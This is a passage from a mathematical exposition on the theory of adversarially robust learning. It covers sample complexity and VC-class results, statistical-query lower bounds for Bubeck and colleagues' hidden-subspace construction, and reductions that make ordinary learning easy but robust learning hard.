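A factor of √d could still matter in practice. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and √3,072 is about 55. If the Gaussian example carried over to such images, which nobody has shown, the training set would have to grow from 50,000 images to almost three million.

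Schmidt and colleagues have experimental evidence that data matter. The network that reached 47% accuracy under attack on new CIFAR-10 images was about 50 percentage points more accurate under attack on its training images. Training had therefore produced a network that was robust on the training images, but that robustness did not fully carry over to new ones. Computational limits alone can't easily explain this gap, although a different training method might have generalised better from the same images.

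The number of extra samples needed for robustness depends on the distribution and sometimes on whether the samples are labelled. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more samples to become robust, but replacing each coordinate by its sign undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single sample is then enough. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) shows that one labelled sample suffices for the Gaussian example if the learner also has enough unlabelled ones.

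### Infinite sets of classifiers

The finite-list theorem requires all the scores to be accurate at once, which can fail when the set of classifiers is infinite. The usual measure of such a set's size is its VC dimension, the largest number of points its members can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension guarantees that choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors works, given enough samples.

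*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows that robust learning has no such guarantee. Its construction starts with 3s points, far apart and all of class 1. For each choice of s of these points, one classifier returns 1 everywhere except at s isolated spots, one within distance r of each chosen point. No two classifiers share a spot. The set of classifiers has VC dimension at most 1, and each classifier labels all 3s points correctly, but an attacker can fool it at its s chosen points.

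Suppose that the data come from only 2s of the 3s points. A classifier whose weak spots are all near the other s points is perfectly robust on these data. A learner with s samples has seen at most half of the points that occur, and any classifier it returns from the set has weak spots near s points. The learner can only guess which unseen points never occur. On average, at least half of the returned classifier's s weak points are among the 2s that occur, so the expected robust loss is at least 1/4.

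For s = 10, the set has about 30 million members, and the finite-list theorem guarantees a robust loss of at most 1/8 from about 150 samples. This is consistent with ten samples being too few. Montasser and colleagues then combine such sets for all values of s into one infinite set, which still has VC dimension 1. No number of samples is enough for robust empirical risk minimisation on the combined set, or for any other method that must return one of its members.

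A learner that may combine several classifiers can avoid the problem. In each of the finite sets, a majority vote among any three members has no weak points, because the other two members outvote each one at its weak points. Montasser and colleagues proved that a method based on voting can robustly learn every set of classifiers with finite VC dimension, but their bound on the number of samples could grow exponentially with that dimension.

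Two papers removed this exponential growth in 2026. Montasser proved that a number of samples proportional to the VC dimension V is enough if the set of classifiers contains a perfectly robust one (*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, 2026). Hanneke and Shaeiri independently proved the same result and extended it to sets whose best classifier has error α. Their extension needs (α + α')/α'² × V samples, up to constants and for a fixed probability of failure. This is the finite-list formula with V in place of log|F|. No method can improve on it in general, because ordinary learning, the case r = 0, needs that many samples in the worst case.

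Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner runs robust empirical risk minimisation on random halves of the data and lets the resulting classifiers vote. To see why this works when α = 0, suppose that q of the examples each have a perturbation that fools the vote when that example alone is left out of the data, and fix one such perturbation for each. A classifier trained on a subset can err at one of these perturbations only if the subset omits the corresponding example. Counting shows that at least a sixteenth of all subsets produce classifiers with q/5 or more such errors. A given pattern of q/5 errors can occur only if the subset omits the q/5 corresponding examples, which happens in only a fraction 2^(−q/5) of subsets, so there must be at least 2^(q/5)/16 different patterns. But a set of classifiers with VC dimension V can produce only about (eq/V)^V patterns, so q is at most 60V, however large the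 data set.

Schmidt and colleagues' finding that robust learning can take more samples than ordinary learning is compatible with this theorem because the theorem concerns the worst distribution. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC dimension of about d, so in the worst case both ordinary and robust learning take on the order of d samples. The Gaussian example is an easy distribution on which ordinary learning needs one sample and robust learning needs about √d, which is still below the worst case.

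### Running time

None of these theorems limits running time, and Montasser and colleagues state that they ignored computation. There may not even be a program that carries out the learner's rule. *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (2024) describes sets of classifiers that no program can learn robustly, even though a program can learn them in the ordinary sense and some rule can learn them robustly from finitely many samples.

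The exact version of Hanneke and Shaeiri's method takes a vote over all 2^n subsets of n samples. A random selection of subsets can replace them, and its size depends on the dual VC dimension. For linear classifiers this is about as small as the VC dimension V, but for some sets of classifiers it is 2^(V+1) − 1. Montasser proved that, for some of those sets, a learner that can access the classifiers only through robust empirical risk minimisation must run it at least that many times, no matter how many samples it has. Even when few runs are enough, the total time depends on how long each one takes, and in the sample bounds each run is a single step.

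The cryptographic task that Bubeck and colleagues added in 2019 also needs little data but a great deal of computation. Each member of the family corresponds to a secret key. A key of b bits has 2^b possible values, each giving one candidate, so the union bound shows that order b samples are enough to determine a robust classifier. But if the cryptographic assumption holds, no polynomial-time learner does noticeably better than chance on every member.

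One run of robust empirical risk minimisation searches through as many as 10^434 candidates for the hidden subspace. A learner may not need to test them one at a time, so their number alone does not make the task hard. In the worked case with three matched moments, a single eigenvector computation found the hidden direction among exponentially many possibilities.

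## Why statistical queries cannot find the hidden subspace

The eigenvector computation that solves the worked case uses the data only through averages. In 1,000 dimensions it needs about 500,000 of them, one for each distinct entry of a symmetric matrix. Most known learning methods also use data only through averages, so Bubeck and colleagues prove their lower bound for every learner that does. When both classes match enough Gaussian moments, no such learner can find the hidden subspace from a manageable number of averages.

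### Learning from averages

Michael Kearns introduced the statistical-query model to make it easier to design noise-tolerant learning algorithms. The learner gets information about the data only by querying an oracle and never sees an individual input. It chooses a query function h, which assigns every input a number between 0 and 1, and the oracle returns separate approximate averages of h for class 0 and class 1. Each answer may be off by up to the tolerance τ. The learner can base each new query on earlier answers, and it outputs a classifier at the end. The model counts only the queries, so the learner can do any amount of computation between them.

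The oracle may return whichever number in the allowed range helps the learner least, so its errors need not be random. The lower bound depends on the oracle being allowed to do this.

A learner with samples can simulate the oracle. The average of h over n fresh samples is typically within 1/(2√n) of the true average, so about 1/τ² samples are enough for one query and roughly T/τ² for T queries. A tolerance of 0.01 requires about 10,000 samples per query, and a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ requires about 10²⁰. A lower bound that holds at a very small tolerance therefore applies even to learners with far more data than anyone could collect.

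In *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques*, Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues list many methods that fit the statistical-query model, including k-means clustering, simulated annealing, standard convex optimisation methods, and principal component analysis, which needs only the averages of products of two coordinates. Bubeck and colleagues add logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent. In 2013 Feldman and colleagues knew of only one algorithm without a statistical counterpart, Gaussian elimination.

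A statistical-query learner can also search exhaustively. The robust loss of a candidate classifier is the average of a function that takes only the values 0 and 1, so one query with tolerance 0.1 is enough to accept or reject the candidate. The learner can therefore always succeed with as many queries as there are candidates, and the lower bound shows that it cannot do far better.

### Exponentially many candidates

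The proof starts by collecting many candidate directions, no two of which are close to parallel. If u is a fixed unit vector in d dimensions and v is a random one, their overlap |u·v| is typically about 1/√d, and it exceeds a given number c with probability at most about 2e^(−dc²/2). N random vectors form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs with an overlap above c is less than N² · e^(−dc²/2). This is below 1 as long as N is below e^(dc²/4), so for any such N there is a set of N directions with all overlaps at most c.

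In d = 100,000 dimensions, the typical overlap between two random directions is 0.003. If the proof allows overlaps up to c = 0.1, then dc²/4 = 250, and the set can contain e^250 directions, or about 4 × 10^108.

For k hidden directions, the candidates are k-dimensional subspaces. The overlap of two subspaces is the greatest length that a unit vector from one can have after projection onto the other. Bubeck and colleagues again draw the candidates at random. They cover the unit vectors of one subspace with a fine grid and bound the probability that any grid point overlaps too much with any of the k basis vectors of the other. The logarithm of the number of subspaces then comes to about

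c²d/k − k · log(k/c),

up to constant factors. The second term pays for the grid. If c is d^(−0.49) and k is a sufficiently small power of d, the number of subspaces is still exponential in a small power of d.

### How much one query can reveal

Write P_v for the density of a class whose hidden direction is v, and G for the standard Gaussian density in d dimensions. The function P_v/G − 1 measures by what proportion the class is denser or thinner than the Gaussian at each point. It depends only on the coordinate v·x, and we can write it as φ(v·x), where φ(t) = A(t)/G(t) − 1 on the line. For any query h,

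(average of h over P_v) − (average of h over G) = E[h(x) · φ(v·x)],

where E stands for the average over Gaussian x. The query reveals something about v only if this difference exceeds τ in size, because otherwise the oracle can return the Gaussian average.

The pairwise correlation of two candidates is E[φ(u·x) · φ(v·x)]. It is large if both are denser than the Gaussian in the same places, and near 0 if their deviations are unrelated. A candidate's correlation with itself is the mean square of φ, which is its chi-squared distance from the Gaussian, χ².

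Suppose that different candidates have pairwise correlations of at most κ in absolute value, that each candidate's correlation with itself is at most β, and that one query differs from its Gaussian average by more than τ for M of the candidates. Multiply some of the M differences by −1 to make them all positive, and add them up. The total exceeds Mτ. It is also the average of h times a signed sum of M functions φ(v·x). Since h never exceeds 1, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that the total is at most the root mean square of that signed sum. Squaring the sum produces M terms of at most β and M(M − 1) terms of at most κ, so

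M²τ² < Mβ + M(M − 1)κ.

If τ² is greater than κ, it follows that

M < (β − κ)/(τ² − κ).

Similarly, in ordinary geometry, a unit vector cannot have a large inner product with many mutually perpendicular unit vectors, because the squares of those inner products add up to at most 1.

Now let the oracle answer every query with the Gaussian average. These answers do not depend on the hidden direction, so the learner's entire sequence of queries is the same for every candidate, and choosing queries adaptively gains nothing. Each query rules out at most M candidates. With N candidates in total, the learner needs at least

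N · (τ² − κ)/(β − κ)

queries to rule them all out. Feldman and colleagues prove this bound for general search problems. If the learner makes far fewer queries and the hidden direction is a random one of the N, the Gaussian answers are very probably all within the tolerance.

### Correlation falls as a power of the overlap

It remains to bound κ. For one hidden direction, Diakonikolas and colleagues did this in 2016 with the Hermite polynomials that also supply the points of A and B. Let H_i = He_i/√(i!). Under the Gaussian, H_i² averages to 1, and the product of two different H_i averages to 0. If χ² is finite, φ has an expansion

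φ(t) = a₁H₁(t) + a₂H₂(t) + a₃H₃(t) + …,

in which a_i is the average of H_i over the distribution A. For i from 1 to m, H_i is a polynomial of degree at most m. Moment matching then gives it the same average over A as over the Gaussian, which is 0. The expansion therefore starts at i = m + 1, and averaging φ² shows that χ² is the sum of the a_i².

Consider two directions with u·v = c. For a Gaussian input x, the coordinates s = u·x and t = v·x are both standard Gaussian, and t = c·s + √(1 − c²)·g with independent Gaussian noise g. Averaging H_i(t) over the noise leaves c^i · H_i(s). For i = 2, for example, (cs + √(1 − c²)·g)² − 1 averages to c²s² + (1 − c²) − 1, which is c²(s² − 1). The pairwise correlation is therefore

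a²_{m+1} · c^(m+1) + a²_{m+2} · c^(m+2) + …,

and its size is at most |c|^(m+1) · χ².

This effect appeared earlier with a fourth power, when the fourth moment along a wrong direction was 3 + c⁴(M₄ − 3), so its difference from the Gaussian value of 3 was scaled by c⁴. Projecting onto a wrong direction adds Gaussian noise to the one-dimensional distribution, which blurs fine details fastest. If the distribution's first m moments match a Gaussian's, the two differ only in fine details.

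Take d = 100,000, m = 9 and overlaps of at most 0.1, and suppose that χ² = 100. This value is generous, since the five-point version of A, which matches nine moments, has a χ² of only about 3 at thickness 0.1. The correlation bound is

κ = 0.1^10 × 100 = 10⁻⁸,

and β is 100. The argument needs τ² > κ, so it covers tolerances above 10⁻⁴. At a tolerance of 2 × 10⁻⁴, for which an honest oracle would need about 25 million samples per query, one query rules out at most 100/(3 × 10⁻⁸), or 3.3 billion, candidates. With about 4 × 10^108 candidates, the learner needs about 10^99 queries.

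The limit of 0.1 on the overlap is a choice made in the proof, since the task itself does not change. A stricter limit lowers the correlations, so the bound covers more accurate answers, but it leaves fewer candidates:

| Largest overlap | Candidate directions | Smallest tolerance covered | Queries needed at twice that tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10^434 | 3 × 10⁻³ | 10^428 |
| 0.1 | 4 × 10^108 | 10⁻⁴ | 10^99 |
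| 0.05 | 10^27 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10^14 |

In the classification task, each query returns two averages, one per class, and either could reveal the direction. If the same bounds hold for B, having two averages per query halves the numbers in the last column.

Sampling errors are random, so an oracle with worst-case errors may seem unfair. Feldman and colleagues also study an honest oracle, which evaluates a yes-or-no query on one fresh sample and returns the result. They prove a lower bound on the number of samples needed with this oracle, which grows like 1/κ if there are enough candidates. In the example, with overlaps of at most 0.1, the bound is about a million samples. This is much weaker than the bound of 10^99 queries, but κ shrinks exponentially as m grows, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially.

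### Several directions at once

With k hidden directions, φ(v·x) gives way to a product. Let u₁, …, u_k be the hidden vectors of one candidate and v₁, …, v_k those of another. The pairwise correlation of the two is

E[(1 + φ(u₁·x)) · … · (1 + φ(u_k·x)) · (1 + φ(v₁·x)) · … · (1 + φ(v_k·x))] − 1.

To bound it, Bubeck and colleagues replaced the Hermite expansion with a Taylor expansion.

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each choice of a set S of u-vectors and a set T of v-vectors. If exactly one of S and T is empty, the term is a product of independent factors that each average to 0, so it vanishes. In the remaining terms, suppose S is at least as large as T (the other case is symmetric).

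Each v_i is nearly perpendicular to the subspace spanned by the u-vectors. We write v_i as the sum of a part perpendicular to this subspace and a small part w_i inside it, where w_i has length at most the overlap c. We then expand φ(v_i·x) in powers of w_i·x, which is a linear combination of the coordinates u₁·x, …, u_k·x. The expansion has terms of order 0 to m and a remainder of order m + 1.

Every product that contains no remainder vanishes. Each of its |T| factors contributes powers of the u-coordinates with a total exponent of at most m, so the exponents add up to at most m·|T|. Since S has at least |T| members, some coordinate t = u_j·x with u_j in S has an exponent l of at most m. This coordinate is independent of everything else in the product, so the product contains the separate factor E[φ(t) · t^l]. That factor is the difference between the l-th moments of A and of the Gaussian,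 which moment matching makes 0.

A surviving product contains at least one remainder, which brings a factor of order c^(m+1). The other factors involve φ and its derivatives, and these can be large because A consists of narrow peaks. A thickness of 1/m keeps the l-th derivative below m to a power proportional to l + 1. After adding up all the terms, Bubeck and colleagues arrive at a correlation of at most

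m^(C₁k) · d^(−C₂m),

where C₁ and C₂ are positive constants that they do not specify. The proof needs m and k to be small powers of d, so that each factor of c outweighs the powers of m and k that come with it.

The first factor is the loss from having many directions, and it must stay smaller than the gain from the second factor. This is why k must stay below a small constant times m · log d/log m.

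A candidate's correlation with itself is (1 + χ²)^k − 1, which also grows quickly with the number of hidden directions, k. With five points and thickness 0.1, 1 + χ² is about 3.9, so the self-correlation is about 750,000 for ten hidden directions and about 10^59 for a hundred. One query could in principle rule out that many more candidates, so the number of candidates must be larger still.

### From detecting to classifying

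So far the argument shows that the learner cannot tell either class from a Gaussian. But the learner's task is to produce a classifier, and it might produce a good one without identifying the subspace.

A learner that receives only Gaussian averages cannot reliably separate the two classes for most candidate subspaces. With any random choices fixed in advance, it outputs the same classifier f for almost every candidate. Since f takes only the values 0 and 1, it can serve as one additional query. For all but a few candidates, the averages of f over class 0 and class 1 are therefore both within τ of its Gaussian average, and so within 2τ of each other.

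The average of f over class 0 is its error on that class, the fraction of inputs that f wrongly labels 1. The average over class 1 is 1 minus the error on that class. The two errors must therefore add up to at least 1 − 2τ, which is 0.9996 at the example's tolerance of 2 × 10⁻⁴. For a coin toss, the sum is exactly 1. Diakonikolas and Kane state a similar result for a single direction and classes of unequal size, where it is hard to do even slightly better than always guessing the more common label.

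Perturbations play no part in this argument. For these distributions it is hard to find any useful classifier, robust or not.

### The parameters of the 2018 theorem

Bubeck and colleagues set m to d^γ for a small constant γ, up to a constant factor in the exponent, and k just below the limit of order m · log d/log m. The rest of the theorem follows:

- The robustness radius is of order √(1/γ), as calculated earlier.
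- The tolerance can be as small as m to a negative power of order k. Since k · log m is of order m · log d, this is 2 to the power −d^(Ω(γ)), where Ω(γ) stands for a positive constant times γ.
- The number of queries is the number of subspaces divided by m^(O(k)), that is, by m to a power of order k. It remains exponential in a small power of d as long as γ is small enough.

An honest oracle would need more than polynomially many samples to reach this tolerance.

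### How large the dimension must be

The theorem holds for all sufficiently large d. We can find out how large d must be by putting numbers into the proof, starting with the overlap of d^(−0.49).

For a single hidden direction, the packing argument with this overlap guarantees e^(d^0.02/4) candidates. In 100,000 dimensions, d^0.02 is only 1.26, so the guarantee is about 1.4 candidates. This is weaker than the trivial bound of d candidates, since any d-dimensional space contains d mutually perpendicular directions. The formula first exceeds d when d is about 10^158, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

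With more hidden directions, the argument needs a larger d, because the grid has to cover a larger subspace. With k = 10 and standard values for the constants, the argument does not guarantee even a second subspace unless d exceeds 10^236.

The number of candidate directions is this small mostly because of the choice of exponent. Two random directions typically overlap by about d^(−0.5), so random candidates barely meet a limit of d^(−0.49). The proof would work with any fixed negative power of d as the limit, provided m and k are small enough powers of d. The example's limit of 0.1 equals d^(−0.2) at d = 100,000, and it gives e^250 candidates instead of 1.4.

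However, the example has only one hidden direction, and its classes are less than half a unit apart. When many hidden directions produce a large radius, the 2018 proof leaves C₁ and C₂ unspecified, so it gives no query count for any particular dimension. It therefore does not establish whether the task is hard at 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, or at 150,000, the size of the panda photograph. An explicit bound at these sizes would need a proof that specifies its constants.

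### A proof without the chi-squared condition

The one-direction bound gives no information if χ² is infinite, as it is when A has isolated points. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024; first appeared in 2023) removed the requirement that χ² be finite. Its theorem requires only that the hidden distribution match the Gaussian's moments up to degree m, exactly or nearly, and it applies to hidden subspaces as well as single directions.

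Their proof also uses an oracle that always returns the Gaussian average, but without a list of candidates or pairwise correlations. It fixes a query h, draws the hidden subspace uniformly at random, and bounds the probability that the average of h over the hidden distribution differs noticeably from its Gaussian average. The proof expands h itself in Hermite polynomials of d variables. The components of degree 1 to m contribute nothing to the difference because the moments match. A component of higher degree contributes only through its projection onto the hidden subspace, and a random low-dimensional subspace captures very little of any fixed component. The probability of a noticeable difference is therefore exponentially small in a power of d, so an algorithm needs exponentially many queries before one is likely to succeed.

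Without the chi-squared condition, the high moments of A may be infinite, so the proof first cuts off the distribution's far tails, which barely changes the average of a bounded query. The Hermite expansion may also fail to converge when averaged over A, so the proof treats the components of very high degree separately.

The more general theorem has somewhat weaker rates. In the 2016 result, the smallest tolerance covered was about d^(−(m+1)(1/4 − c/2)) · √χ², where c is now a small constant that controls the number of queries. The new one is about

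d^(−((1−λ)/4 − c)m) · Γ((m + k)/2)/Γ(k/2),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial, and λ is a constant below 1 such that m and k are at most d^λ/log d. For m = 10, k = 1, c = 0.05 and λ close to 0, the 2016 bound reaches down to about d^(−2.5) · √χ² and the new one to about 30 · d^(−2). The leading 1/4 in the exponent cannot be improved in general, since Diakonikolas and colleagues give an example that a single query of tolerance d^(−(m+2)/4) solves.

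For the 2018 task, this means the statistical-query bound does not depend on the thickness of 1/m. It holds even at thickness zero, where lattice algorithms, which are not statistical-query algorithms, find the hidden direction quickly. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the theorem's one-direction case to quantify the uncertainty of an estimated mean when an unknown share of the data is corrupt.

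The newer theorem also loosens the limit on the number of hidden directions. That limit had kept the radius below √(log d), and Bubeck and colleagues had asked whether a radius of about that size was the largest possible for a hard task. With k = d^0.2, m = d^0.1, λ = 0.25 and c = 0.01, the gamma-function factor is at most about d^(0.1m) and the first factor is d^(−0.1775m). The bound therefore covers tolerances down to about d^(−0.08m), which is still exponentially small in a power of d. Both classes match m moments, so the step from detecting to classifying works as before.

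The distance between the two classes is still of order √(k/m), which is now d^0.05. A task that is hard in the statistical-query model can therefore have a robustness radius that grows as a power of the dimension d, faster than any power of log d. Because the exponent is small, however, d^0.05 overtakes √(log d) only when d reaches a few quadrillion, ignoring constant factors.

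## The added coordinate that makes ordinary learning easy

The hidden-subspace task is just as hard for ordinary learners as for robust ones, so the lower bound does not yet show a difficulty specific to robustness. Image classifiers, by contrast, are easy to train to ordinary accuracy but hard to make robust.

Bubeck and colleagues get a task with that combination by adding one coordinate, the label coordinate, to every input. If y is an input of the original task, the new input is (0, y) when y belongs to class 0 and (ρ, y) when it belongs to class 1, where ρ can be any sufficiently small positive number.

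A classifier that returns 1 whenever the label coordinate is at least ρ/2 makes no errors. It is linear, and standard methods such as logistic regression can find a linear separator from polynomially many samples. A learner designed for this construction needs no data, because the same classifier is correct for every hidden subspace.

The linear classifier is also very fragile. Adding ρ to the label coordinate of a class 0 input, or subtracting ρ from that of a class 1 input, makes the coordinate look exactly like that of the other class. If ρ = 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions, where a typical input has length 100, a perturbation of length 0.01 is enough to make the classifier misclassify any input. The vote over 100 hidden directions described earlier does not use the label coordinate and withstands perturbations of length almost 1.5.

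### Overwriting the label coordinate

Bubeck and colleagues note that their proof for the original task also works for the new one. A shorter proof uses a direct reduction that turns any robust learner for the new task into an ordinary learner for the original task.

Suppose a learner makes T statistical queries on the new task and returns a classifier f that is robust with radius r ≥ ρ and error α. Someone with access only to the original task can run this learner as follows.

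1. When the learner submits a query h, submit two queries to the original oracle, h(0, y) and h(ρ, y), each as a function of y alone.
2. Pass on the class 0 average from the query with 0 and the class 1 average from the query with ρ. These are valid answers on the new task, with the same tolerance.
3. When the learner returns f, output the classifier g(y) = f(0, y).

The last step sets the label coordinate to 0 for every input, so g can be used on inputs whose class is unknown. This leaves a class 0 input (0, y) unchanged and moves a class 1 input (ρ, y) a distance ρ to (0, y). Since f has to be right everywhere within distance r of all but a fraction α of inputs, g errs on at most a fraction α of each class.

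So 2T queries are enough to solve the original task. Any classifier found with fewer queries than the original bound has two errors that add up to at least 1 − 2τ, where τ is the tolerance. T must therefore be at least half the original bound unless α is almost 1/2. With fewer queries, a robust learner can't do noticeably better than a coin toss.

The same reduction works for learners that use samples. It can attach the right label coordinate to each training input because the classes of those inputs are known, and it attaches a 0 to each new input.

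### The radii that are hard

The theorem of Bubeck and colleagues covers every radius above ρ. Overwriting the added coordinate with the midpoint ρ/2 instead of 0 extends the reduction to every radius r ≥ ρ/2, because (ρ/2, y) is ρ/2 away from both (0, y) and (ρ, y).

It cannot go any lower. A perturbation shorter than ρ/2 never carries the label coordinate past the midpoint, so below that radius the linear classifier is itself perfectly robust. The difficulty of the task jumps at a single point:

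| Robustness radius | A robust classifier | Finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Below ρ/2 | Threshold on the label coordinate | No data needed |
| From ρ/2 to a constant times √(1/γ) | Vote over the hidden directions | Exponentially many queries |
| Larger | Not guaranteed to exist | – |

Here γ is the constant that sets the number of matched moments, d^γ. The designer can shrink ρ without changing the hidden distributions, so the middle range can begin as close to zero as desired. The theorem can therefore guarantee robustness at a large radius and still rule out learning it at a tiny one. The number of samples is still not an obstacle in the middle range, since a learner with unlimited time can drop the label coordinate and use order d samples as before.

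### Perturbations bounded in every coordinate

Attacks on images usually limit the change to each pixel value, which is a bound on the maximum norm. Bubeck and colleagues carry their result over to this norm with a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of entries +1 and −1 whose rows are all perpendicular to one another. With four coordinates, it replaces (x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) by the four sums

x₀ + x₁ + x₂ + x₃,
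x₀ − x₁ + x₂ − x₃,
x₀ + x₁ − x₂ − x₃,
x₀ − x₁ − x₂ + x₃.

Matrices of this kind exist whenever the number of coordinates n is a power of two, and we can pad other inputs to such a size with extra Gaussian coordinates. The transformation rotates the input and multiplies every Euclidean length by √n.

If an attacker changes each new coordinate by at most r, the change has Euclidean length at most r√n, and undoing the transformation shrinks that length to at most r. A classifier that withstands Euclidean perturbations of length r on the old inputs therefore withstands maximum-norm perturbations of size r on the new ones.

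The hardness must also survive, and it does because the label coordinate enters each of the n sums with coefficient +1. Moving it by ρ/2 changes each new coordinate by exactly ρ/2, so overwriting it takes a perturbation of the same size in the maximum norm as it did in the Euclidean norm.

After the transformation, no single coordinate is enough to predict the label well. With n = 1,024 and ρ = 0.1, the mean of each coordinate is 0.1 higher for class 1 than for class 0, but each coordinate has a standard deviation of about 32, so guessing the class from one coordinate is right about 50.06% of the time. Averaging all 1,024 coordinates cancels every other term and leaves exactly x₀, which is 0 or 0.1 with no noise. The panda example relied on similar arithmetic.

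The drawback is that inputs are larger. The largest coordinate of a typical input now grows like √(d log d), and at n = 1,024 a radius of 1.5 is only about 5% of a coordinate's standard deviation. In the Euclidean version, the same radius exceeded the standard deviation along any one direction.

### A recipe for any hard task

The reduction needs only a task that is hard to learn and has a robust solution, plus a copy of the label that a small perturbation can erase. It does not use the hidden subspace, so one could object that the theorem is about hard tasks in general and has little to do with adversarial examples.

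Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) proved a formal version of the objection in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*. They start from any hard learning problem on strings of n bits, write each bit 2k + 1 times, and append the correct label as one last bit. A learner can solve the ordinary problem by reading the last bit. An adversary who may flip k bits can change that bit but not the majority in any block of 2k + 1 copies, so taking the majority of each block and applying the original rule is a robust solution. By the same overwriting argument, a robust learner for the long strings would give a learner for the original problem.

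The robustness comes from the repetition, which uses far more bits than necessary. With n = 1,000 and k = 100, the strings have 201,001 bits, of which the adversary may flip 0.05%. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that an error-correcting code adds redundancy more efficiently, needing only about n + k log n bits. That is about 2,000 bits here, of which the adversary may flip 5%. The number of samples needed does not depend on k.

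Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, call the appended label the "BPR trick", after the initials of the 2018 authors. They apply it to a function with a secret key, whose values no efficient algorithm can predict without the key. Class 0 consists of random strings followed by the function's value, and class 1 of random strings followed by the opposite value, all protected by an error-correcting code. A classifier that has the key tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits. (Bubeck and colleagues use the trick again themselves, in their task based on a pseudorandom generator.)

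Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, hides the fragile copy of the label in the differences between pairs of coordinates instead of giving it a coordinate of its own. The first member of each pair is a random number between 0 and 1. The second is the same number for one class and is larger by 2ε, wrapping around at 1, for the other. Each coordinate alone is uniformly distributed in both classes, but subtracting one member of a pair from the other reveals the label. Changing each coordinate by ε erases this signal. The other half of the input encodes a string from which the label is extremely hard to compute, so a robust classifier, in Nakkiran's words, "has to in some sense actually solve the problem" of computing it.

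One of Degwekar and colleagues' tasks has no appended label in any form. Class 0 consists of the codewords of a random linear code, and class 1 consists of the same codewords with every bit flipped. A learner can tell the classes apart perfectly by solving linear equations. Once an adversary flips a few random bits, the equations no longer hold exactly, and telling the classes apart becomes a version of learning parity with noise, which cryptographers assume to be hard. Efficient robust classification is still possible with a secret piece of information about the code. The shortcut is part of the data's structure, so the objection that someone planted the answer is weaker. Whether real images contain predictive but fragile features is a separate, empirical question.

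### What the hidden subspace adds

The recipe needs a hard task to start from. Gourdeau and colleagues assume that one exists, and Degwekar and colleagues assume that certain cryptographic functions exist. The bound for the hidden subspace does not need such an assumption, but it applies only to statistical-query algorithms.

An unconditional bound of this type is not hard to get by itself. Let the label indicate whether an unknown subset of n bits contains an odd number of ones. The pairwise correlation is 0 for two different subsets and 1 for a subset with itself. The counting argument from the previous section then gives a lower bound of about 2^n · τ² queries, or 10²⁴ for n = 100 and τ = 0.001. Repeating the bits and appending the label produces a robust task that is just as hard for statistical queries.

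But that robust task is easy for an algorithm that sees individual samples. Majority votes restore the original bits, and Gaussian elimination finds the subset from little more than 100 inputs. In 2018, the only problems Bubeck and colleagues knew of with both exponential statistical-query hardness and a polynomial-time algorithm involved linear equations of this kind. Their own task has real-valued inputs and no such equations, so they believed it was hard for every efficient algorithm.

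The hidden-subspace task also has a robust solution without any encoding of finished inputs. The k hidden directions serve the same purpose as the repeated bits, since each gives evidence about the same label and the classifier takes a vote. However, the directions carry independent draws instead of copies, and most of the 2018 proof goes into showing that k such draws together remain hidden. The recipe contributes only the last step, which turns a task that is hard for all learners into one that is hard only for robust learners.

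### What "exponential separation" compares

Bubeck and colleagues describe their result as an "exponential separation between classical learning and robust learning". This is literally correct, because on the same distributions an ordinary learner needs no queries and a robust learner needs exponentially many.

However, the ordinary learner returns a threshold on the label coordinate, while the robust learner has to find the vote over the hidden directions. Without the label coordinate, finding that vote is just as hard even when nobody perturbs anything. The robustness requirement only rules out the threshold, so the size of the separation measures how hard the underlying task is, and a designer could make it larger or smaller by choosing another task. On other data there may be hardly any separation. For exactly Gaussian inputs and rules with few inputs near their boundary, *Geometrically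 Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) gives a robust learner that takes about as long as the best ordinary ones when the radius is small.

The distinction also explains how the theorem fits with a positive result that seems to contradict it. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020) shows that any ordinary learner for a set of classifiers can be used to build a robust one. The method replaces each training input with all its allowed perturbations, runs the ordinary learner repeatedly on reweighted selections of these, and combines the resulting classifiers by vote. The number of runs grows only as the square of the logarithm of the number of perturbations. For a CIFAR-10 image whose 3,072 values may each move by up to eight steps, this means on the order of 76 million runs. However, the method as written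 also has to list about 10^3780 perturbed copies of each image.

The building block must be an ordinary learner that works on every distribution some classifier in the set labels correctly, including the perturbed data. Logistic regression on the label coordinate does not qualify, because at radius ρ/2 or above, the perturbed copies of both classes include points whose label coordinate is ρ/2, and the threshold can no longer separate them. An ordinary learner that succeeded on those copies would solve the hidden-subspace task. Montasser and colleagues therefore cite Bubeck and colleagues as strong evidence that no efficient reduction works in general.

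## What the bound says about gradient-based training

Nearly everyone who trains a neural network uses some form of gradient descent. Bubeck and colleagues classify stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, as a statistical-query method. If they are right, no network trained with SGD can become robust on their construction in a feasible number of steps. This conclusion assumes that every gradient is an average over the data and that an approximate average is no more useful than the answer to a statistical query.

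### From gradients to queries

Let L(w, x, y) be the loss of a network with weights w on an input x with label y. Gradient descent moves each weight w_j against the derivative of the average loss, which equals the average of ∂L/∂w_j over the data. While the weights are fixed, ∂L/∂w_j depends only on the example (x, y), so it is a valid query function once the learner clips it to a bounded range and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1.

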